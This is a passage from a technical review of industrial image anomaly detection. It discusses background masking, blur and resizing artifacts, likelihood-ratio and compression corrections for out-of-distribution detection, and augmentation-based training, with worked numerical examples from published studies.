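The average benefit of masking is harder to establish. On MVTec AD with one normal image, masking and rotated copies of that image together raised the AUROC by about two points. For screws, rotation alone raised it from 65.6% to 89.2%, which adds 1.6 points to the average over 15 categories. Masking can't have contributed much to this average because it applied to only five categories. Damm and colleagues did not mask the five textures, and the masks for bottles, cables, metal nuts, transistors and zippers failed a check on the first normal image. Such failures are common when the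 object fills more than half the picture. All 12 VisA categories passed the check, and Damm and colleagues report clear gains from masking for capsules, macaroni and circuit boards.

Masking only the test images avoids the false outline that filling produces, because the pixels don't change, but the store of normal features still contains background. If the belt shows through a hole in a metal part, the patch in the hole closely matches a stored belt patch and gets a low score. An operator could also remove the belt patches from the store, but any belt that the mask fails to remove from a new image would then look like a defect.

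The size of the mask can also change the score. AnomalyDINO averages the highest 1% of patch distances, or between two and ten patches depending on the resolution and the mask. Suppose a defect covers two patches at a distance of 0.5 and all other patches are at 0.1. With 200 patches left after masking, the score is the average of two patches, 0.5. With 1,000 patches left, it is the average of ten, $(2\times0.5+8\times0.1)/10=0.18$. A mask that lets in too much background can therefore lower the score of an image with a small defect, even if the background looks normal.

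Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *FB-CLIP*, weaken background features instead of dropping them. Their detector uses no normal images of the product. It builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and compares each picture with learned descriptions of a normal and a damaged object. One module estimates a typical background feature $b$ and replaces every patch feature $f$ with

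$$\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12\,(1-\cos(f,b))\,(f-b).$$

The more a patch resembles $b$, the less the second term contributes.

Used alone, this module lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD from 67.1% to 44.8%, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that $b$ is a poor estimate of the background. The formula computes $b$ from the first half of the patch features, which in the usual row-by-row order cover the upper half of the image, including much of the object.

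A separate module that halves the weight of suspected background patches reached 92.2% without the subtraction and 92.4% with it. On VisA, the subtraction lowered the result from 88.4% to 87.8%. The module's large gain is weak evidence for masking, because the module also adds trained attention layers and combines neighbouring patches. It also identifies the foreground partly by how unusual a patch looks, so it can emphasise an odd speck on the belt as easily as a scratch.

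### Zeroing the score map

Masking the final anomaly map needs no retraining and works with any detector that produces one. It removes alarms in the background but doesn't change the scores on the object, which the background may have influenced through the receptive field.

*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) shows that some detectors rely on the background much more than others and need a remedy. It compares six detectors on MVTec AD's ten object categories, first with the original backgrounds and then with random textures in their place. With the random textures, PatchCore's average performance fell from 98.2% to 89.1%, and that of MMR, a teacher-student detector, from 97.2% to 80.5%. U-Flow, which estimates how probable the features are under a model of normal data, lost only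 1.8 points.

In their own method, Diaz-Bone and colleagues mark the object in one to five reference images using a segmentation network. A second program transfers the marking to each new image by matching features. They widen the resulting mask slightly and apply it to MMR's score map. They tested the method mainly on AeBAD-S, a set of pictures of aircraft engine blades. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced the dataset, which has training images with black, grey and blue backgrounds and separate groups of test images whose background, lighting or viewpoint is changed.

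The full method raised the average AUROC from 84.7% to 88.2%, a gain of 3.5 points. But it also adds synthetic normal images to the training set and lets the teacher network adapt to the blades. The ablation, which tests the components separately and together, allows a comparison with and without the mask:

| Other changes to MMR | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask | Gain from mask |
|---|---|---|---|
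| None | 84.7 | 85.8 | 1.1 |
| Synthetic normal images | 86.0 | 86.6 | 0.6 |
| Adaptable teacher | 85.7 | 86.8 | 1.1 |
| Both | 87.2 | 88.2 | 1.0 |

The mask accounts for about one of the 3.5 points. On the original MVTec AD, where backgrounds are plain, it raised the AUROC from 98.3% to 98.5%. The ablation does not cover the version with random textures, where a mask could have helped most.

The results for the separate AeBAD-S groups are consistent with the mask reducing reliance on the background, but they do not prove it. The full method gained 6.2 points on changed backgrounds and between 2.2 and 2.9 on the other groups. The ablation gives only averages over all groups, so the mask's share of the 6.2 points is unknown. Unmodified MMR had more difficulty with changed viewpoints, which a background mask does not address. It scored 79.9% on them, compared with 84.4% on changed backgrounds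 and 85.6% on unchanged conditions.

The width of the mask involves a trade-off. A mask that followed the outline closely gave a slightly higher AUROC but cut off defects at the edge of the blade, especially fractures, and the measure of how well the map located defects collapsed. Widening the mask by 40 pixels brought these defects back, along with a band of background. Diaz-Bone and colleagues combine the two by using the wide mask but capping its scores at the highest score inside the narrow one:

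$$A(p)=\min\Big(A_{\text{wide}}(p),\ \max_q A_{\text{narrow}}(q)\Big).$$

This makes the fracture visible on the map. But if the detector scores the image by the maximum of the map, the cap makes that score the same as with the narrow mask alone. A fracture entirely outside the narrow mask could therefore appear on the map without raising an alarm.

Lowering anomaly scores along edges can make a detector miss more problems, as Jagt (2026) found in *Anomaly Detection for Cluttered, Multi-Instance E-grocery Stock Containers* with a detector modelled on AnomalyDINO. The images show containers full of overlapping groceries, and the outlines of normal packages caused many false alarms. Jagt lowered the scores along these outlines, added a filter for harmless debris, and used text recognition to find wrong products. False alarms fell from 1,414 to 201 in 2,996 normal images, but the share of problem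 containers missed rose from 10.7% to 39.0%. The comparison covers all three additions together, so lowering the outline scores accounts for only part of the change. A higher threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses. The original detector may still be better for an operator who cares most about missed defects.

### When the defect changes the mask

When a mask is computed separately for each image, a defect can change the mask. For example, if the corner of a ceramic tile has broken off, a segmentation program that follows the visible outline treats the missing corner as background, and the score map becomes zero where the corner should be. The break may also cause the program to leave out half the tile, along with any other defects on that half.

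Masking most clearly risks hiding a defect when a part is missing or misplaced, because the evidence lies where the part should have been. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore did not mask MVTec AD's transistor images. Damm and colleagues found that their mask for transistors also removed some of the object.

Filling creates the opposite problem. If a broken tile gets an unusual mask, the detector flags it because of the mask's unusual black outline. This improves the AUROC on a test set in which only broken tiles get unusual masks. In use, however, a dim lamp or a reflection could produce similar masks on good tiles and set off false alarms. The mask has then replaced the detector's reliance on the background with a reliance on lighting.

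A swap test can detect this if the tester runs it twice. The tester changes the lighting in both runs, but the program computes a new mask in the first and reuses the old mask in the second. If the score changes much more in the first run, the lighting affects the score mostly by changing the mask.

A fixed mask is drawn once and used for every image, so a defect cannot alter it. However, the camera and product must stay in the same place. If the product shifts by a few pixels, the inspected area includes a strip of belt on one side and misses a strip of the product on the other.

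### What classifiers could still learn from masked images

Most of the evidence on what information remains after masking comes from experiments with supervised medical classifiers. Many of these experiments blank out the object and keep the surroundings.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed more and more of the lesion from pictures of moles and skin cancers. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible, then covered it with a black rectangle, and finally with a black square of at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture, or 70% of the area. At each stage, they trained and tested a new network on pictures altered in the same way. Even with the large square, the network did better than the 67% AUROC that 157 dermatologists achieved in an earlier study with the lesions in full view.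 The pattern was similar when the training and test pictures came from different collections, though accuracy was lower.

The comparison with dermatologists is loose, because they judged a different set of 100 pictures. Bissoto and colleagues also enlarged the black squares where a lesion did not fit and centred them on the lesion, so the squares could still reflect the size and position of large lesions. Melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. The rest of the signal must come from the remaining skin or from traces of how the picture was taken. Bissoto and colleagues list dark corners, ink marks, gel bubbles and rulers among the possibilities.

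Because each network was trained on masked pictures, the experiment does not show whether a network trained on complete pictures uses the same cues. Masking only the test pictures tests this more directly, but the black shapes may cause errors because they were absent from the training pictures. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an earlier study in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well certain networks recognised COVID-19. If so, those networks could recognise the disease from the area outside the lungs alone. The same paper cites work in which a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of audio recordings.

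A blacked-out lung still leaves its outline in the image. One way to reduce this shape information is to enlarge the mask step by step until it no longer follows the organ. *Mask of truth* (2024) does this with X-rays with the lungs removed and X-rays showing only the lungs, and combines different masks in training and testing.

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, a standard step that removes the skull and other tissue from a brain scan, as an operator would mask the surroundings in an image. They trained the same type of network with and without skull-stripping on 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. Accuracy was 71% on whole heads and 82% after skull-stripping.

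To test whether the network used brain tissue texture, Tinauer and colleagues reduced the skull-stripped scans to pure black and white at three brightness levels. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. In the attribution maps, much of the importance was on the outline of the brain, which the mask had created. They conclude that skull-stripping had introduced a shortcut.

The accuracy figures alone do not fully support that conclusion. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries medical information. The black-and-white scans also keep some of the brain's inner structure, including the fluid-filled spaces. Accuracy reached 78% even without skull-stripping, on whole-head scans reduced to black and white at the highest brightness level. After correction for multiple testing, only 120 of 600 comparisons with the network for stripped scans showed a significant difference.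 The attribution maps make it plausible that the network used the new outline, but they cannot show whether it relied on brain shrinkage or on errors in the mask.

An anomaly detector trained only on skull-stripped scans of healthy brains would have the same ambiguity. It would learn the usual brain outline as normal and give a high score to a shrunken brain, but also to a healthy brain if the stripping program had removed part of it by mistake. Stripping the same healthy scans with a second program and comparing the scores would show how much they depend on the mask.

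## Filtering the input and correcting the score

Cropping and masking don't change the product's own pixels, so any noise in those pixels stays. To reduce its effect, an operator can filter the whole image before the detector runs, or change how the detector computes its score. In their resizing experiment, which tests filtering directly, Kauffmann and colleagues found that smoother images made a nearest-neighbour detector miss more defects.

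### Dividing the score among frequencies

The detector, D2Neighbors, compares images pixel by pixel. Kauffmann and colleagues kept the five MVTec AD categories in which its F1 score was above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that come from real defects, with recall $R$, the share of defects that raise an alarm:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

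In the attribution maps, most of the anomaly score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from background pixels. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues divided the score among spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, such as uneven lighting, while high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine noise.

They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns $v_k$. The patterns have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance to a stored image $u$ splits exactly into one term per frequency:

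$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2=\sum_k \big(v_k^{\top}(x-u)\big)^2.$$

The method first divides the anomaly score among the stored images, giving most of it to the closest ones. It then divides each image's share in proportion to these terms. Transforming an image to frequencies and back returns the same image, so the analysis does not change the detector's output.

The defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies highlighted the border of the bottle, the text on the capsules, specks on the pills, wood grain and the bristles of the toothbrush. Several of these features belong to the product, but the high frequencies also contributed to the score across the background. This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to anything that changed the fine noise in its images.

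### Changing the resizing method

The original photographs are larger than the detector's 224 by 224 pixel input, so software has to shrink them. A fast method copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores those in between, which turns fine texture into pixel-level noise. An antialiased method smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted their detectors to images shrunk with the fast method, then tested them on images of the same products shrunk with each method.

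They also tested PatchCore and two versions of D2Neighbors with other distance exponents, and repeated every test with the input blurred. These are the average F1 scores in their 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study.

| Detector | Fast resizing | Antialiased resizing | Fast resizing, with blur | Antialiased resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, exponent 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
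| D2Neighbors, exponent 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, exponent 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Cleaner images can lead to missed defects. Suppose noise adds 6 to every score, a defect adds 4, and the threshold is 8. A good product scores 6 and passes, while a defective one scores 10 and is flagged. If antialiasing reduces the noise's contribution to 1, the scores fall to 1 and 5, so both products pass. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, describes the extreme case, in which a detector treats every item as normal because the images have become less noisy.

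The AUROC in this example is 1.0 before and after the change, and lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the defect again. An operator who knows that the resizing software has changed could therefore refit the detector or reset the threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to correct the detector, because otherwise somebody would have to repeat the adjustment for every system that depends on it. They report F1 scores rather than AUROCs, so their results do not show how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

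The F1 scores also make the detectors look better than they were. In MVTec AD's test set, 109 of the 132 capsule images and 141 of the 167 pill images are defective. A detector that flagged every image would have an F1 score of 0.90 on capsules and 0.92 on pills. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 and 0.92. In the earlier comparison of three detectors by Kauffmann and colleagues, a kernel density estimator, which is very similar to D2Neighbors, had an AUROC of only 56.2% on capsules.

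An average F1 score of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed corresponds to a precision of about 0.88. The five categories together have about four defective test images for every good one, so D2Neighbors must have flagged roughly half the good products even before the resizing changed. The rise in missed defects to 26% is still real, but a return to an F1 score of 0.92 on capsules or pills is little evidence that a remedy has produced a useful detector. Scores on toothbrushes and wood are more informative, because flagging every image would score only 0.83 and 0.86 there.

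### Blurring the input

The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 by 11 pixels around it. Kauffmann and colleagues describe this as pruning the high frequencies. They used a similar approach to remove text features from the image network CLIP. They added the blur before fitting the detectors, so the stored examples and all later images pass through the same filter. In the worked example, the blur might reduce the noise to 0.3 under either resizing method and the defect's contribution to 3, so a threshold of 2 would work for both methods.

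When the resizing method changed, the detectors with blurred inputs lost at most one point of average F1. D2Neighbors still fell from 0.95 to 0.93 on wood, so it may still rely a little on the artifact there. On toothbrushes, it scored 0.98 under both methods with the blur, compared with 0.93 and 0.85 without it, which is the clearest sign that blurring also made the detector better at finding defects.

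Most of PatchCore's loss without the blur came from the toothbrush category, where its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Scores in the other four categories fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and their average fell from 0.93 to 0.91. The toothbrush test set has only 42 images, so a few changed decisions can move its score a lot.

Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin bent bristles that mark a defective toothbrush, so PatchCore's features no longer captured them. But an 11 by 11 blur should weaken thin bristles even more, and with the blur PatchCore still scored 1.00 on toothbrushes under the fast method and 0.98 under the antialiased one. A mismatch between smooth test images and noisy stored examples would explain both results better. Fitting PatchCore to antialiased images without a blur would help distinguish the two explanations, but the preprint doesn't include that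 run.

### What blur costs on fine defects

The width of a defect determines how much of it survives a blur. For a Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance keeps approximately these fractions of its original value:

$$\text{independent pixel noise: }\frac{1}{4\pi\sigma^2},\qquad \text{a line one pixel wide: }\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=2$ pixels, noise keeps 2%, the line keeps 14%, and a broad stain keeps nearly everything. The line is much fainter, but it stands out from the noise seven times as clearly as before. A single-pixel defect keeps 2%, the same as the noise, so it stands out no more clearly than before.

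Blurring can therefore help detect hairline cracks if pixel noise hides them. It hurts detection if the main disturbance is smooth, such as a shift in lighting or a product that sits slightly to one side, because blurring barely reduces those. The calculation applies to detectors that compare pixels. The effect is harder to predict for PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained network.

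The toothbrush results suggest that blur need not harm the detection of thin defects. But adding the blur lowered PatchCore's score on wood from 0.98 to 0.95, the only category where it did so under the original resizing. The difference is only a few images, and Kauffmann and colleagues do not report results by type or width of defect. An operator who inspects for hairline cracks would need to test the blur on examples of them, at the resolution the detector uses. At 224 pixels, an 11-pixel window covers about 5% of the image's width.

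Resizing was the only change in conditions tested on the anomaly detectors. Blur preserves average brightness, so it should do little about a weaker lamp, and the frequency analysis had found artifacts in the low frequencies too. Blur can even increase the effect of lighting relative to that of defects. Suppose a darker image adds 2 points to the score and a defect adds 4. If blur reduces the defect's contribution to 3 and leaves the lighting's at 2, lighting goes from half the effect of a defect to two thirds. For a hairline crack that keeps only 14% of its 4 points, lighting would have more than three times the crack's effect. In a swap test that uses the average effect of a defect as its unit, this relative increase would appear as displacement.

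### Changing the distance exponent

D2Neighbors adds up the differences between pixels after raising them to a power $p$:

$$d_p(x,u)=\sum_i |x_i-u_i|^p.$$

The usual squared distance has $p=2$. A higher exponent gives more weight to a few large differences and less to many small ones. Suppose 40,000 background pixels each differ from the stored image by 0.05 because of noise, and 100 pixels differ by 1 because of a defect. The defect contributes 100 for any exponent. The noise contributes 2,000 with $p=1$, 100 with $p=2$ and 0.25 with $p=4$. The defect's share of the distance rises from 5% to 50% to nearly 100%.

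On average, the results followed this pattern. After the change to antialiased resizing, exponent 1 lost 19 points of F1, exponent 2 lost 12 and exponent 4 lost 8. The individual categories were less consistent:

| Exponent | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 |
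| 4 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 |

Much of the average advantage of a higher exponent comes from the capsules. They lie on a rough surface that produces fine noise all over the image, while their defects cover a small area. On bottles and toothbrushes, the score for exponent 4 fell the most and was the lowest after the change, possibly because antialiasing alters sharp edges more than flat areas, and bottles and bristles have many strong edges.

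A high exponent makes the detector more sensitive to small, high-contrast artifacts. If a reflection changes 50 pixels by 2, the largest difference possible on the detector's scale, it contributes 100 with $p=1$, the same as the defect in the example, but 800 with $p=4$. Raising the exponent helps with noise that is spread thinly over the image but can worsen false alarms from glare or a displaced edge. Once the blur had removed most of the noise, the exponent made almost no difference, and all three versions averaged 0.92 or 0.93 on the antialiased images.

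### Combining detectors with different faults

Because the density estimator, the autoencoder and the deep one-class detector in the earlier comparison went wrong in different places, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged their scores, a technique they call bagging:

$$o_{\text{Bag}}(x)=\tfrac13\big(o_{\text{KDE}}(x)+o_{\text{Auto}}(x)+o_{\text{Deep}}(x)\big).$$

Before averaging, they rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, because the detector with the largest scores would otherwise dominate the average.

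Averaging the detectors' scores reduces the effect of an artifact that only one detector responds to. Suppose a defect adds 2 to each of three rescaled scores, and each detector also adds 3 for a different artifact. The average still adds 2 for the defect but only 1 for each artifact. If all three detectors respond to the same artifact, the average adds the full 3. The density estimator and the autoencoder could both respond to fine noise, for example, because both compute distances between pixels.

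An operator who previously used only the deep detector is now also exposed to the faults of the other two, which is a mild form of displacement. In the example, the density estimator's artifact and the autoencoder's artifact each add 1 to a score they did not affect before.

Kauffmann and colleagues plot the average results but give no figures for the combination. It had a lower AUROC than the deep detector alone. In their results by category, the deep detector averaged 87.9%, the density estimator 63.6% and the autoencoder 63.1%, so the combination averaged in two much weaker detectors. The combination had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep detector, and Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first on both measures together.

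That ranking is weak evidence that the combination relies less on the wrong pixels, because a lower AUROC alone reduces the Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the combined maps as still relatively far from the true defects, but covering a wider range of features and overlapping with the defects more often. They expect this to help the detector generalize but did not test it under changed conditions.

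They compare the average to a logical "or", in which an alarm from any one detector would be enough, but an average is a weak version of this. With three independent detectors, a defect that raises only one rescaled score by 3 raises the average by 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the defect stands out by 1.7 standard deviations instead of 3. Taking the highest score would preserve the detection but also every false alarm.

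### Subtracting a background model

Other score corrections come from research on generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images. An obvious anomaly score for such a model is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the likelihood it assigns to an image $x$. Researchers have mostly tested this score on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising images from a different dataset. A defect changes much less of an image than a change of dataset does, so the results only partly apply to inspection.

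The score can fail badly on this easier task. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traces such failures to background content. It treats an input as two independent parts, a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. In pictures of clothing or handwritten digits, most pixels are black and easy to predict. A model trained on clothing gives digits a high likelihood because they contain even more black. The correlation between likelihood and the proportion of black pixels was 0.85.

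Their correction trains a second model on the same images after replacing some pixel values at random, usually 10 to 20% of them. This should destroy the meaningful content but leave the general background statistics. The corrected score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log p_{\theta}(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\approx\log p_{\theta}(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S),$$

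where $\theta$ is the main model and $\theta_0$ the background model. A low value marks an anomaly. The background cancels only if both models predict it equally well.

The correction raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% on clothing against digits, and from 9.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using other outside images, such as typed letters for the clothing model, but did not use the final test sets for this.

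"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" also tested the method on short DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise bacteria discovered after those in the training data. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria. The correction made the score roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. This is good evidence that the method can reduce reliance on a specific nuisance, although new bacteria remained difficult to recognise.

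Sensor noise that is new to both models is harder to correct. Suppose the main model gives an unexpected pixel value in a plain area a probability of 0.000004, while the background model, which was trained with random pixel replacements, gives it 0.0004. Each such pixel then adds $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits to the image's anomaly score, whether it belongs to a scratch or to noise. The correction works better for background patterns present in training than for new artifacts. Ren and colleagues did not test changes of camera, lighting or resizing.

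### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihood depends mainly on how complex an image is. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. They also measured complexity as an image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 about as badly as likelihood did, with an AUROC of 7.7% for file size and 8.3% for likelihood.

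Their correction subtracts the file size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per colour value:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

A higher score means a more anomalous image. A file compressor can be seen as a general-purpose model that gives an image the probability $2^{-L(x)}$, so the score is again a likelihood ratio. The compressor replaces the background model and needs no training.

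Serrà and colleagues tested the correction on two generative models. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from those before it, and Glow turns an image into random noise through reversible steps. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent, for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Outside images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
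| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Photographs from TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

The correction works best when the outside images are much simpler than the training images. With PixelCNN++, it barely helped on CIFAR-100 and reduced performance on TinyImageNet, though both datasets share some object types with CIFAR-10. *Resultant* (2024) lists this among the limits of the explanation, which does not apply when normal and outside images are about equally complex, as images of good and defective products usually are.

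The choice of compressor also matters. With a Glow model trained on clothing, the AUROC against digits was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3%, or chance, with JPEG2000. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, JPEG2000 was the best of the three. The corrected score therefore depends on how the compressor handles the images, which is unrelated to whether a product is defective.

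In the earlier inspection example, noise contributes 6 to the uncorrected score and the defect contributes 4. Suppose the compressor assigns 6 to the noise and 3 to the defect. After subtraction, the good product scores 0 and the defective one scores 1. If the noise falls to 1, these scores stay the same, so they no longer depend on the noise. But the correction also removes three quarters of the defect's contribution, and a small error in the compressor's measurement of the noise could hide the rest.

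### Where the likelihood corrections failed

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) found that both corrections worked poorly on variational autoencoders, generative models that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. These models separate different kinds of images less widely than Glow does. When both were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 images took an average of 4.05 bits per colour value to encode with Glow and 4.12 with the variational autoencoder. Images of pure noise took 9.38 bits with Glow but 5.98 with the autoencoder.

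Noise compresses badly, so subtracting file size lowers its anomaly score a lot. With Glow, a noise image's file would have to be 5.33 bits per value larger than a photograph's for the two to look equally normal, but with the variational autoencoder, 1.86 bits is enough. The correction can then make random noise look more normal than a real photograph, even though the uncorrected model ranked them correctly.

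Xiao and colleagues propose a different correction for these models. For each new image, they adjust the code to fit that image as well as possible and measure how much the likelihood improves. A large improvement suggests that the image is unlike the training data. This correction raised the AUROC from 16.1% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 16.5% to 99.9% on clothing against digits. However, the method requires a separate optimization for every image, which could be too slow for a production line.

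Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a similar bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects the part of their likelihood that comes from low noise levels. Its complexity-corrected ratio performs about as well as the best methods based on other generative models.

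Kamkari, Ross and colleagues explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) why a model can give simple images a high likelihood yet never generate them. Likelihood is a density, so a very thin region can have a high density but contain little probability. Suppose 99% of the probability lies in a flat cloud that extends 1 unit in two directions, and 1% lies in a line-shaped cloud that extends 1 unit in one direction. Both are 0.001 units thick in the remaining directions. The density at the centre of the line is then about ten times higher than at the centre of the flat cloud, but only one in a hundred of the model's generated images would come from the line.

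Kamkari and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which images can vary around a given point. An image counts as normal only if both its likelihood and this dimension are high. The method needs no file compressor or second model, and they report that it matches or exceeds the best methods that use the same types of generative model.

If the resizing software improved, this correction could make an inspection system reject good products. Antialiased images vary less from pixel to pixel, so they would probably have a lower local dimension than the noisy training images, and a method that treats unusually simple images as anomalies might reject them. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch simpler images, but an inspector wants a good product to pass even if its image is smoother.

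## Randomizing lighting, compression and style

Blurring reduces a detector's sensitivity to fine noise by removing the noise from every image. No simple filter does the same for a yellowing lamp, because its effect can be as smooth and as large as that of a real defect. An operator can instead vary the artifact in the training images, which engineers call augmentation. Software makes altered copies of the normal images, for instance darker, more heavily compressed or in different colours, and the operator trains the detector on both the copies and the originals. The copies provide evidence, missing from uniform training images, that these properties can change while the product stays normal. Nobody has to label the conditions, because the software makes the changes itself.

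### What altered copies do in each kind of detector

A nearest-neighbour detector has nothing to train, so the altered copies go into its store. If $\phi(t(u_i))$ is the feature of normal patch $i$ after alteration $t$, the score of a patch-memory detector becomes

$$o(x)=\max_k\,\min_{i,t}\,\lVert\phi_k(x)-\phi(t(u_i))\rVert.$$

Each score is the distance to the nearest stored patch, so adding randomized patches can only lower scores or leave them unchanged, including the scores of defects. Suppose brightness is the only feature, normal wood has a value of 0.7, and a stain has a value of 0.5. The stain's score is 0.2. Once the store also contains wood darkened to 0.6 and 0.5, the score drops to zero. The detector compares each patch separately, so it accepts a dark patch in the middle of a bright plank.

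Choosing one alteration for the whole image would preserve part of the difference:

$$o(x)=\min_t\,\max_k\,\min_i\,\lVert\phi_k(x)-\phi(t(u_i))\rVert.$$

The best compromise, wood darkened to 0.6, still leaves both the clean wood and the stain 0.1 away. The method requires a separate search for every alteration. The store also grows quickly, since five brightness levels, three contrast levels and four compression levels make 60 versions of each image.

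Storing copies doesn't fix the fault that Kauffmann and colleagues found, in which smoother resizing lowered the scores. Suppose each noisy image in a comparison adds 3 to the squared distance. A noisy test image then scores 6 against a noisy stored image, and a smooth test image scores 3. After the operator adds smooth copies to the store, these scores fall to 3 and 0, but switching the resizing method still changes the score by 3.

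Another option is to penalize a network during training if its features change when an image is altered. A one-class detector trained on altered copies already has such a penalty, because its loss pulls the features of all the copies toward the same point. However, the network may learn to give every image the same features, which satisfies the penalty perfectly but leaves it unable to find defects.

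Randomizing the lighting needs more care when a detector compares two outputs. An autoencoder has to reproduce the dim lighting in a picture of a good product. If it learns to turn darkened images back into bright ones, its reconstruction will be too bright, and the difference will count as an error. Similarly, in a teacher-student detector, the teacher is fixed and its features change with the lighting. If the student's features don't change too, the two sets of features will differ on a dark picture of a good product, and the score will rise.

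### Generalized normality learning

*Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) addresses the problem during both training and testing. Its method, generalized normality learning (GNL), builds on a teacher-student detector called RD4AD. The teacher extracts features at three levels, from edges and colours up to larger shapes. A trainable bottleneck compresses these features, and the student rebuilds them, starting with the largest shapes. At each position, the detector adds up the mismatches between the teacher's features and the student's across the three levels, and the highest total is the anomaly score.

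GNL's training has four steps:

1. AugMix, a program that blends several randomly altered copies of an image, makes two new versions of each normal image.
2. One loss compares the bottleneck features of the original and the altered versions: $L_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'_k))\big]$, where $N=2$.
3. Another loss, $L_{\text{lowf}}$, makes the same comparison at the student's last block, which rebuilds edges and colours.
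4. The usual RD4AD loss, $L_{\text{ori}}$, asks the student to reproduce the teacher's features of the original image. The total is $L=0.9\,L_{\text{ori}}+0.05\,L_{\text{abs}}+0.05\,L_{\text{lowf}}$.

Cao and colleagues removed the AugMix operations that could turn a good product into an anomaly, such as slanting and shifting. A network that ignored these changes might also ignore a bent or misplaced part.

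During testing, GNL makes the features of each new image more like those of a normal training image, which it picks at random. It does this after the teacher's first two blocks. It sorts the feature values of both images and moves each test value toward the training value of the same rank:

$$c_{(i)}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,c_{(i)}+\alpha\,v_{(i)},$$

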